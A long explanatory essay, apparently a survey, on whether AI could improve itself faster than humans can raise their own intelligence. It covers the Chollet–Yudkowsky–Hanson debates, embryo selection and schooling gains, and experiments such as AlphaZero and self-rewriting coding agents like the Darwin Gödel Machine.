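This conclusion mostly follows from the assumptions. If the supply of discoveries is fixed and the best ones go first, there must be a ceiling, but the model doesn't determine how high it is or how quickly an AI would reach it. Suppose each discovery is worth about 9% less than the one before (the old value divided by 1.1) but makes the AI 20% faster at finding the next. The AI would then use up the supply in six times the time it took to make the first discovery. Its progress would accelerate throughout, and the total gain would be eleven times the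 first discovery's value. Chollet allows that progress might look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. New fields also add to the supply, though he thinks they get harder to find as well.

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet added that human ability lies mostly in culture and tools rather than brains. On his view, civilization has therefore been in a loop of self-improvement for a long time, and better brains would not change it much. The writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in a New Yorker essay that Choe Lab (2021) excerpted, citing double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates as tools that help people invent more tools. Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

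Yudkowsky answered point by point in a reply published by his research institute, MIRI (2017). He thinks geniuses tell us very little about the limits of intelligence, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the usual size or ten thousand times as fast. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean no human could reach the Moon.

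Chollet claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In response, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but had only ordinary computers for their experiments, progress might be fifty times as fast. He guesses that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed them up by a factor of five at most. These are only guesses, but it is hard to believe that faster researchers would make no difference.

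He partly agrees that science has recently made steady rather than accelerating progress. He blames badly run institutions and the limits of human brains, which can't hold a whole field and must relearn everything each generation. People are also bad at pooling their thinking. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online.

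MIRI replied to the claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress by pointing to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. This refutes the general claim but not the claim that science progresses linearly, because an economy can grow by making more of the same goods without making discoveries any faster.

Chollet is still right that discoveries get harder to make and that science has needed far more people to keep up. But those extra people came from growing populations and budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that almost any technology improves itself under a loose definition. It sets a stricter standard, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside resources. Science has never come close to accelerating without more outside resources. An AI that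 could do research would supply some of the extra effort itself, so the question is whether it could do so faster than the problems got harder. Economists have measured how quickly problems get harder in many fields.

### Is an AI really easier to edit than a brain?

Caplan's critics assumed that an AI would benefit from being able to access its own code. Changing a program is easier than performing brain surgery, but this may be because today's programs are so much simpler than the people who write them, and because programmers have spent decades developing languages that spare them the details of the machine. Moving charges on a memory chip is no easier than moving synapses in a brain if you don't know which ones to move. An AI as complicated as a human mind might have as much trouble understanding itself as we have understanding ourselves.

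This seems right, and today's models already illustrate it. Engineers can't read a model's weights, and knowing exactly how they trained it gives them little help in editing it by hand, much as knowing how children develop would give a surgeon little help in editing an adult's beliefs.

An AI could still improve without understanding itself, because experiments on it are easy to run and reverse. Engineers can copy a model, change the copy, test it and discard it if it is worse, which nobody can do with a brain. They can also test a thousand copies at once. Brains evolved through trial and error, without anyone understanding them, but each trial took a generation.

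*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives an example of a crude edit to an AI that still works. If two image generators share an architecture but have had different extra training, averaging their weights can produce a working model that combines the two, even though nobody knows what the individual weights mean. Averaging two people's synapses would not produce a person with the skills of both.

Trial and error has its own limits. Some changes can't be judged without a full training run, and some skills can only be tested slowly, in the world. A change might also pass every test but damage something nobody thought to check. *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists the growing resources needed to check improvements among the factors that could limit long-term growth. Being easy to copy may also do more to increase the number of AIs than to make each one better. So an AI does have an advantage over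 a brain, but it comes more from how easily the AI can be experimented on than from its readable code, and its size depends on how long each experiment takes.

### Cannell's case for scale and culture

Even with perfect access to its own design, an AI might not find much to improve. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both neuroscience and AI, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that the human brain has a standard primate design and is just somewhat larger and trained for longer. He credits the human lead over apes almost entirely to language and culture, the one-time gain that Yudkowsky had already considered. AI models learn from human writing, so in Cannell's view they have inherited that gain.

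He also thinks a radically better design is unlikely to turn up soon, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced similar brain designs in distantly related animals, and AI researchers have now arrived at neural networks too. Hanson holds a related view and compares minds to cities. Few people would move to a new city just because it had a better street plan than New York's, since most of New York's value lies in what has accumulated there. Yudkowsky answers that small differences in design can matter enormously, just as dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not reach someone who is 90% like him.

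Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* attributes this kind of success to scale, since such programs played far more games than a human expert could in a lifetime and learned no more from each game than a person would. Go is also so simple that a small, fast network suits it better than a brain does. One reader replied that AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a video game much more complicated than go.

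Another reader asked about Einstein, who was much better at physics than other people but presumably had no more raw computing power. Cannell answers that fame exaggerates such differences, because whoever makes a discovery first gets most of the credit. He adds that about 100 billion people have lived, and none of them seems to have been ten times as able as John von Neumann. This is reasonable evidence that the human design has a ceiling, but it doesn't show that other designs have the same one.

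The claim that culture can transform a species only once is also open to doubt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists division of labour among many AIs as one of three ways AI could improve itself, alongside better designs and better data. If AIs could share what they learned more fully than people can through speech, they might gain a good deal from a culture of their own.

Cannell's argument about scale is stronger. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky thought that a mind roughly as clever as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996. But as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts, progress since 2012 has depended heavily on running old methods with far more computing power.

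But that isn't obviously reassuring if scale matters more than design. A brain has to fit inside a skull and learn within a lifetime, while an AI can grow as its data centre expands. A fixed architecture would then limit people much more than it would limit an AI.

Cannell expects AIs to transform the world, because they can run faster than people and go on learning indefinitely. His argument is mainly against a take-off lasting days or weeks. A new design needs a new training run, and he estimated in 2023 that a week on all the world's high-end AI chips might not be enough to train even one generation beyond the human level. There are many more chips now, so this limit is looser. Some readers who accepted much of his argument still thought AI might improve about a hundredfold in six to twelve months. That is slower than the take-off debated in 2008, but still fast.

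## How far can human intelligence be upgraded today?

With few exceptions, people can't upgrade their own brains. Schooling raises scores on intelligence tests, and companies now sell parents predictions of which of their embryos will score highest. How much these exceptions matter depends on how large the gains are, whether they build on one another and how long they take.

### Why brains are hard to improve

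The parts of a brain evolved together. Yudkowsky would like people to become much more intelligent, but he argues that each part is adapted to how the others work now, so a change that looks like an improvement may disrupt the rest. For example, human ancestors evolved larger frontal lobes, but enlarging them further might disrupt other parts of the brain.

People with Williams syndrome give some reason for doubt. They lack a small stretch of chromosome 7, and the back of their cortex is smaller than usual while the front is close to normal, so their frontal lobes are large relative to the rest. They tend to be very sociable and talkative, but as children they often have no fear of strangers, and some never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon thinks frontal signals win out over weaker ones from elsewhere in the brain. (They may also talk well simply because talking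 is what they can practise.)

Even if one change worked, the next would have to work in a brain that was already unusual. Yudkowsky expects the brain to tolerate only a few such changes.

People often recover skills after a stroke as other areas of the brain take over, which suggests that a brain could adapt to a modest change. Yudkowsky's argument about the brain's fragility is therefore a stronger objection to making someone a hundred times as intelligent than to making a child slightly cleverer than her parents.

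To pick out the changes most likely to work, Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed asking why evolution has not already made them. An updated version by Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, accepts three kinds of answer:

- **Conditions have changed.** A newborn's brain accounts for about 60% of its metabolism, and a large head makes birth dangerous. Now that food is plentiful and caesareans are available, slightly more brain growth might be worth the cost.
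- **Evolution could not get there.** Engineers have tools and materials that evolution lacked, and they can start from a goal and work backwards.
- **People value something else.** Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring. A mediocre technician could not design a BMW but could turn one into a crude rain collector, if that were what he wanted.

By this test, mathematical and reading abilities are promising targets for enhancement. Our ancestors did not need either, so selection never favoured them specifically. Bostrom and colleagues think fairly minor changes to the brain might improve both a great deal, though perhaps by weakening smell or navigation. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are less promising. Sleep has functions besides saving energy, and scientists don't fully understand them, so cutting it could do hidden harm.

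A proposal that passes the test still needs a method, and finding one by trial and error is much harder with brains than with software. Surgeons can't restore a brain from a backup, and some damage, such as a gradual change in what a person cares about, might take years to notice.

### Schooling

Schooling is the best-tested way to raise intelligence scores. Its effect is hard to measure because children who do well on tests also tend to stay at school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies that get around this problem in different ways and cover 615,812 people in total.

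| What the studies compared | Gain per extra year of education | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar early test scores who then had more or less education | 1.2 IQ points | The early test measures ability imperfectly |
| People who were and weren't affected by a law that lengthened schooling | 2.1 points | Shows the effect only on those who would have left early |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 points | No study checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood |

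One of the strongest studies used a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Districts adopted the reform at different times, more or less at random, which allowed a fair comparison. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, the study estimated from military tests of more than 100,000 men at about age 19 that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points.

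*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used a different method, with genetic variants linked to longer education as a stand-in for random assignment, and estimated a similar gain of about 2.4 IQ points per extra year of education.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether these gains add up over many years, and they thought the benefit might shrink with each further year, so it would be a mistake to multiply the figures by twelve or sixteen. The figure for higher education is also doubtful. Suppose two students get the same score at 12, but one was having a bad day. She is more likely to go to university and to do well on a later test, so university will seem to have raised her intelligence even if it had no effect. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, the estimated benefit shrinks once the analysis allows for this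 kind of error.

Some of the improvement is knowledge of what schools teach. In the studies based on starting dates, a year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on tests of school subjects but by only 3.8 on other tests. Still, 3.8 points is not trivial, and the studies of longer compulsory schooling found that gains remained in people around 70.

Schooling does not seem to alter the brain's basic structure. Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (Judd and Kievit, 2025) compared brain scans of people born just before and just after the cutoff. Decades later, the extra year had made no detectable difference to the overall size of the brain, the thickness of its cortex, its main connections or any of the regions examined. Only about 10% of the people in the sample would have left school at 15 without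 the law, so the study could have missed a small effect, and brain scans can't show individual connections between nerve cells. Still, the result is what we would expect if education upgrades intelligence without changing the brain's architecture.

### Brain training, drugs and rising test scores

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as in mental arithmetic. People who practise it, for example by spotting when a letter matches the one shown three steps earlier, get much better at the exercise and somewhat better at similar ones. Researchers who compared them with people who had spent the same time on another demanding activity mostly found little or no difference in how much their general reasoning improved.

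Stimulants such as caffeine, modafinil and methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) help people stay awake and concentrate. In healthy, rested people, they tend to improve test performance only a little and not on every task. The effect wears off. A scientist who works longer hours on modafinil may get more done, but taking it for years will not make later doses more effective.

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, without any deliberate attempt to make people cleverer. This trend, known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, produced the largest recorded gains. Over thirty years it comes to nine points, more than most parents could hope to add to a child's IQ by choosing among embryos today. But it isn't clear how far the higher scores reflect a greater ability to do research.

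Nobody is sure what caused the rise. *SRG 4*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that the rise may be ending. Its readers suggested better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead as causes. One of them estimated that falling lead levels might have raised American teenagers' scores by five points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, but by very little after that. Much of the Flynn effect may have come from removing things that held brains back. Such gains are worth having, but they can't be repeated once the harm is gone.

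### Choosing among embryos

In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and implant one at a time. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted first.

A simple formula gives the average benefit:

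*gain = selection intensity × spread of predicted scores among siblings*

Selection intensity is how far the best of a group stands above the group's average, measured in standard deviations. For the best of ten it is about 1.54. The spread is the standard deviation of the predictions, and it depends on how good the predictor is. Suppose the predictor explains 10% of the variation in IQ:

1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so across the population the predictions have a standard deviation of √0.1 × 15, or about 4.7 points.
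2. Siblings differ less than strangers because they have the same parents. About half of all genetic variance is found within families, so the spread among siblings is 4.7 ÷ √2, or about 3.4 points.
3. The best of ten embryos should therefore beat the average by 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points.

More embryos and better predictors both help, but adding embryos gives sharply diminishing returns:

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the predictor explains 10% | Gain if it explains 33% |
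|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 20 |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, took about 33% as the upper limit on the variance in IQ scores that a predictor based on common genetic variants could explain with the tests then in use. It also explains why selecting from more embryos brings diminishing returns. After ten embryos, the next has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far, but after a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and the improvement will probably be smaller.

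Published estimates for current predictors are close to the worked example, and people on opposite sides of the debate give similar figures. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, estimates that parents choosing among ten embryos could gain at most about 6 points. *How to Make Superbabies*, which enthusiastically supports genetic enhancement, estimates a gain of 3 to 7 points from commercial screening.

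Real families can expect a smaller gain. A typical round of treatment yields about five healthy embryos, so few families have ten to choose from, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the weaker predictors of 2016, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that choosing the best of ten would in theory add about 3 points. With the actual embryo numbers and losses from two groups of patients, the calculated gain fell to 0.4 points in one and 0.7 in the other. Better predictors have since raised these figures, but embryos can still be lost during freezing, implantation or pregnancy.

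Predictors also work less well within families than between strangers. Parents with genes linked to high scores often provide homes that raise scores too, so part of a predictor's accuracy comes from differences between homes. That part doesn't help in choosing between siblings, who share a home. If the predictor were a third less effective among siblings, the 5 points in the worked example would fall to about 3.5. Most of the genetic data also comes from people of European descent, and predictions for everyone else are less accurate.

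In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly, who has worked for companies that sell this kind of screening, discusses why most parents don't simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. They also care about the risk of disease, and the healthiest embryo may not have the highest score.

### Many generations in a laboratory

Selection would be much more powerful if no one had to grow up between rounds. Carl Shulman described a way to do this in 2009, now usually called iterated embryo selection. In the version given by EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, a laboratory would:

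1. test a group of embryos and keep those with the best scores;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, in six months or less;
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
4. repeat until the genetic changes have added up.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) thought that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years, and that combining it with eggs and sperm made from stem cells could have very large ones. They calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points if done once, up to 65 if done five times in a row, and up to 130 if done ten times. These figures are higher than those in the worked example because they assume a much better predictor, with a spread among siblings of 7.5 points. The figures for repeated selection are upper limits,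 since each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next would need.

The meaning of the largest of these numbers is unclear, because IQ scores rank people against the rest of the population and there is nobody to compare with someone who scores 230. Selection can push a trait far beyond its original range, but it can also harm the animal. Modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s and often have weak legs and hearts. Yudkowsky's warning about parts that evolved together applies much more strongly to ten rounds of selection than to one.

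The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The EA Forum entry cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such cells. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) lists artificial wombs and very cheap, reliable embryo testing among the requirements for doing this on a large scale. Researchers would also need to show that the children would be healthy, and *Methods for strong human germline engineering* proposes a primate research centre to check this.

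Both kinds of embryo selection work with genetic variants that people already have. One round gives parents a child they could have had anyway, so the basic plan of the brain does not change. Ten rounds could produce combinations that no human has ever had, and at some point the results would start to look like an architectural upgrade.

### Editing genes

Another option is to edit an embryo's DNA. *How to Make Superbabies* argues that editing would improve on selection because its returns diminish less. Selection requires ever more embryos for each extra IQ point, while an editor can keep correcting variants in the same embryo, and even a very clever person's genome contains thousands of variants that slightly lower IQ.

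Editing genes to raise intelligence faces two large problems. The first is that a polygenic score can predict intelligence without identifying which variants affect the brain. Variants that sit close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so the score can rely on a variant that has no effect itself but sits near one that does. Editing that variant would achieve nothing. The second problem is that each edit adds very little and carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere. If the average edit were worth a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 150 edits, all in the right place and none harmful.

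Actual gene editing is far from this. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene editor made for him. The treatment corrected a single faulty gene in his liver and was not designed to change anything his children would inherit.

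Research on editing many genes at once is also mainly about disease. *Embryo editing for intelligence*, an abandoned set of notes from 2016, now refers readers to a 2025 paper by Peter Visscher and colleagues, which discusses such editing as a possible future branch of medicine.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, often through surgically implanted electrodes. Interfaces have let paralysed people control a cursor or a robot arm, and have let people who had lost their speech talk through a synthetic voice. These devices restore abilities that other people already have. Someone who can type would gain too little from moving a cursor by thought to justify brain surgery.

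Bostrom doubted that interfaces would do much more than this for healthy people. *SRG 4* summarises his reasons. Implants carry serious health risks, and eyes, ears and hands are already good at getting information in and out. A faster connection might not help, because the brain would still have to make sense of what came through it. Reading a physics textbook is slow mainly because physics is hard to understand. Sending knowledge from one brain to another is even harder, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

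A stronger version of the idea would let a computer do some of the thinking. The computer would improve while the brain stayed the same, so nearly all the improvement would eventually come from the computer. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, expects that such a pairing would soon effectively be an AI system.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation would avoid many of these problems. Scientists would scan a particular brain in enough detail to simulate it, and the simulation would think as that person did. They could then copy the simulated mind, try a change on the copy, and go back to the original if the change failed.

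An emulation could also be upgraded without any understanding of how brains work, by running it faster. Speeding up every part by the same amount would keep the parts suited to one another, which answers Yudkowsky's objection. The simulated person might have trouble dealing with an outside world that seemed slower, but could still do mathematics or write software.

Such a scan is a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A year later another group mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, about the size of a grain of sand.

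Emulating a brain also takes more than a wiring diagram. Biologists mapped the 302 nerve cells of a roundworm in 1986, yet decades later they still could not simulate everything it does. The map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next or how those effects change as the animal learns. Shulman thinks advanced AI could develop brain emulation quickly. If so, people might get this upgrade only after AI had overtaken them.

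### How long each round takes

A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with "person" in place of "machine". The logic holds up about as well as it did for machines, but the rounds take far longer:

| Route | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Schooling | A year for each gain of perhaps 1 to 5 points, and every child starts again from the beginning |
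| Stimulants | Hours, but the gains don't build on one another |
| Choosing or editing an embryo | At least 20 years before the child can do research |
| Repeated selection in a laboratory | Perhaps six months a round, then at least 20 years for the child to grow up |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Years to design, test and implant each new device |
| Brain emulation | Unknown, but possibly very short once an emulation is running |

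Suppose choosing an embryo adds 5 IQ points and the child is ready to improve the method at 25. A century then allows four rounds and a gain of about 20 points, if each round adds as much as the first. This assumes the children want to study genetics, and most won't. The few who do will join thousands of researchers whose parents did not use embryo selection, so their extra points will hardly affect how fast the field advances.

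Repeated selection would shorten only the laboratory stage. Ten rounds of six months would take five years and might produce a very large gain, but the result would be a baby who could not contribute to the research until she had grown up and trained. The laboratory could start an eleventh round without waiting for her. A child who begins as an embryo chosen in December 2026 will be old enough to start a doctorate in about 2049. By contrast, Ord expects many of the loops in AI research to take months or years, and a finished model can start work on its successor the same day.

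## What can an AI improve with its architecture fixed, and what by changing it?

People have become more capable over the past ten thousand years almost entirely without changes to the architecture of their brains. They learned more, divided up the work and built better tools. An AI can improve in the same ways without a new network design, often much faster because it runs on a computer.

### The advantages of running on a computer

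*From AGI to ASI*, which comes from Google DeepMind, lists six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones. None of them needs a new architecture, and all of them grow as computers improve. Most have a human counterpart, though usually a much weaker one:

| Advantage | What it means for an AI | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | A language model can take in several books in seconds | Reading and talking |
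| Fast thinking | Faster chips speed up each step, and more chips allow many lines of thought at once | Thinking for longer, or sharing a problem among several people |
| Large memory | The model can memorise much of the internet and keep a great deal in mind at once | Notes, libraries and search engines, which someone still has to read |
| Changing hardware | The AI can move to a better computer, perhaps without stopping | None |
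| Exact copying | A copy has the same program and everything the original has learned | Teaching, which takes years and passes on only part of what the teacher knows |
| Sharing experience | Copies can pool their records, or even the changes that training makes to their weights | Conversation and writing |

Copying may matter most for research. A human scientist takes about twenty-five years to grow up and train. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that a company with one artificial researcher could run about twenty copies within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing more.

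The copies would all have the same blind spots, though. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, tested thirty coding agents built on a single family of models. On 23 of 55 tasks, most of the agents failed, and on at least one task all thirty failed. So twenty copies of one researcher are probably less useful than twenty researchers who think differently from one another.

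Today's models can reason at length before they answer, or make several attempts and choose the best, but this extra thinking time helps only if they use it well. Chess programs, for example, became strong by getting better at choosing which lines of play to check.

So much speed may even have a drawback. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people have to form deep, compact ideas because they can communicate so little at a time, and that a machine without this limit might never need to. Language models pick up many ideas from human writing, but it is less clear whether they can form equally good new ones.

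### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but their rules. It is the clearest example of how far a system can improve while its design stays fixed. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The loop works like this:

1. The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense.
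2. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it uses the network to guide a search of 800 simulated continuations, most of them starting with promising moves, and it chooses its move from the results.
3. It saves each position, along with the moves that the search favoured and the result of the game.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's first guess at a move comes closer to what the search favoured, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the real result.
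5. The improved network guides the next round of games.

Suppose the network assigns moves probabilities *p* and predicts a result *v*, the search assigns the same moves probabilities *π*, and the game ends with result *z*. Training reduces *(z − v)² − π·log p*, plus a small penalty for large weights.

A game-playing program chooses better moves by looking ahead than by relying on its first guess. AlphaZero trains its first guesses to match the results of looking ahead, and better guesses then make looking ahead more effective. The program can therefore keep learning from a slightly stronger version of itself, without an outside teacher.

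AlphaZero learned chess without any change to its network structure, search method or training rule. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training. In nine hours it played about 44 million practice games, using some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Most of the improvement came early, and its rating then rose only slowly.

### Why research is harder than chess

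AlphaZero benefited from two features of chess that most fields lack. The rules are exact, so a computer can play millions of valid games without interacting with the outside world. A program can also recognise checkmate without human judgement. Playing against itself also helped AlphaZero because its opponent was always exactly as good as it was.

Suppose an AI proposes a new way to train language models. A small trial can give misleading results, and a full training run takes weeks or months. Even after a full run, a higher score on test questions may not mean that the model has become better at research, the skill it needs for the next round of self-improvement.

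According to *From AGI to ASI*, self-improvement needs plentiful feedback that measures general ability and still works when the AI is better than the people judging it. Nobody yet knows how to provide such feedback, and without it the process might stall or even go backwards. The paper calls this the evaluation problem. Ord similarly worries that abilities may level off on tasks without answers that a computer can check, because much recent progress in AI has come from training models on tasks that have them.

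When researchers repeatedly trained models on whatever the models wrote, the models stopped improving or got worse. AlphaZero avoided this because it learned from the results of a search, which were better than its first guesses. Language models can do something similar by reasoning for a long time, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training on those.

This works best in mathematics and programming. A program called Lean can check every step of a formal proof, though not whether the theorem was worth proving. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers from OpenAI, many with proofs in Lean.

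AI research falls between chess and an ordinary science. Like chess, it has useful scores, such as how well a model predicts text, and its experiments run on computers. But each trial takes longer than a game of chess, and a good score is only a rough guide to what the researchers want.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

A coding agent is a language model with a scaffold for writing software. It can work on its own scaffold because the scaffold is an ordinary program and programming has clear tests. Engineers call the model "frozen" in these experiments because its weights never change.

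Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the best-known example, the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin version makes a change and tests whether it helped.

It began with one simple agent, which used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each round then went as follows:

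1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few working descendants have the best chance.
2. Another model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough, and the strongest agents attempt 200.
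5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, with hidden tests to check each solution. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing a few lines at a time and replacing part of a file. They also began making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%.

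The researchers also ran versions with some part of the method missing:

| Version | Score on SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| The starting agent | 20% |
| Always modify the latest agent, with no archive | 23% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% |
| The full method | 50% |

The version that reached 39% is a fixed improver in Yudkowsky's sense, because the agent writing the modifications never changed. It produced better and better coding agents, but progress soon tapered off. With the full method, about half of the new agents could still edit code, compared with a third when the starting agent wrote all the modifications. This is direct evidence that letting the improver improve can help.

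The result is less impressive considering the cost. A full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. The researchers compared the two after the same number of rounds, so nobody knows how far the fixed improver would have got with the same budget.

The scaffold improvements did not always carry over to other models. Moving the best SWE-bench scaffold to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised that model's score from 19% to 59.5%. But the best scaffold from a second experiment, on a set of programming exercises called Polyglot, added only about one percentage point to the scores of two Claude models. Some of what an agent learns about improving its scaffold may be specific to one model.

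### The successors of 2026

Later projects changed which agents learn from which, when the editing happens and how much of the system can be edited. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models each improved a very basic scaffold on three sets of tasks. Scores rose in all nine combinations, by up to 132% of the starting score.

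In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each branch of the agents' family tree learned only from its own history. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, instead had two parent agents pool their code changes, failed attempts and test results before each made a new agent. The best agent solved 71% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% at the start.

Part of this rise came from switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. A comparison system without sharing had the same switch and produced about as many agents, but reached only 56.7%. The difference of about 14 points is a fairer estimate of what sharing added. The system with sharing did about as well as the best open scaffold designed by people, which scored 71.8% with a different model.

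The Darwin Gödel Machine still couldn't edit its procedure for turning a failure into a suggested improvement, which its designers had written specifically for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put that procedure inside the code that the agent could rewrite. The new system did about as well as the old one on coding. It also learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and wrote the scoring rules for training a simulated robot, two tasks on which the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine made little or no progress.

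The most interesting test was whether skill at improving carried over to a new subject. The researchers took agents that had evolved on papers and robots and gave them the job of building a marker for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The part of the agent that makes improvements was not allowed to change during this test:

| What the researchers carried over | Gain in marking accuracy after 50 rounds |
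|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 percentage points |
| Only the part that does the tasks | 10 |
| Only the part that makes improvements | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

So the system had learned something general about how to improve an agent. For example, it had added a log of which changes helped and a memory of its earlier mistakes and plans. The 62-point gain is a bit misleading, though, because the starting agent scored zero for not putting its answers in the required form, and some of the gain came from fixing that.

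The advantage also shrank with time. When the researchers let the improver keep changing for 200 rounds, the agents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Experience helped the system early on but did not clearly raise the limit of how far it could improve. The researchers note that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

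### Why improving a scaffold runs out

Ord expects loops like these to level off. An AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, which makes this one of the fastest ways for it to improve itself. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Once the scaffold makes good use of the model, there is little left to gain until the model itself gets better. Ord thinks a frozen model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might improve somewhat but is very unlikely to take off.

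The experiments mostly support his view. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, had a frozen model rewrite both its scaffold and its strategy for rewriting scaffolds. On four text-based games of moderate difficulty, the share of each game it completed rose by 15 to 39 percentage points. Rewriting did not help on NetHack, a very hard dungeon game that was beyond the model's ability.

Even some of the gains may have come from reasoning the model could already do. Zhou turned off step-by-step reasoning while the model played the game and turned it on while the model rewrote the scaffold. The scaffold could therefore store the results of thinking that the model might otherwise have done during the game.

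Bad feedback can stop the process even earlier. In *VERSE* (2026), a model improving another agent's scaffold could also edit its own. At first it filled its scaffold with untested lessons, and no later round beat the starting point. When it could test each draft change on a practice task before submitting it, editing its own scaffold gave the best results of all the methods compared.

Bobadilla-Suarez suggests that the limit on improvement may be higher than it looks. More attempts with the same tools bring diminishing returns, but a new tool can let even a frozen model find solutions it couldn't find before. If so, progress might come in bursts before it stops. He proposes an experiment to test the idea but has not run it.

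### Retraining a model on its own work

If the scaffold has reached its limit, an AI can next improve its weights without changing its architecture. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* ("harness" means scaffold), Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) improved the weights of two small models. The models had to look up flights, hotels and sights and plan a trip of several days that met a list of requirements. A separate model, Kimi K3, suggested changes to the scaffold, so this was not pure self-improvement.

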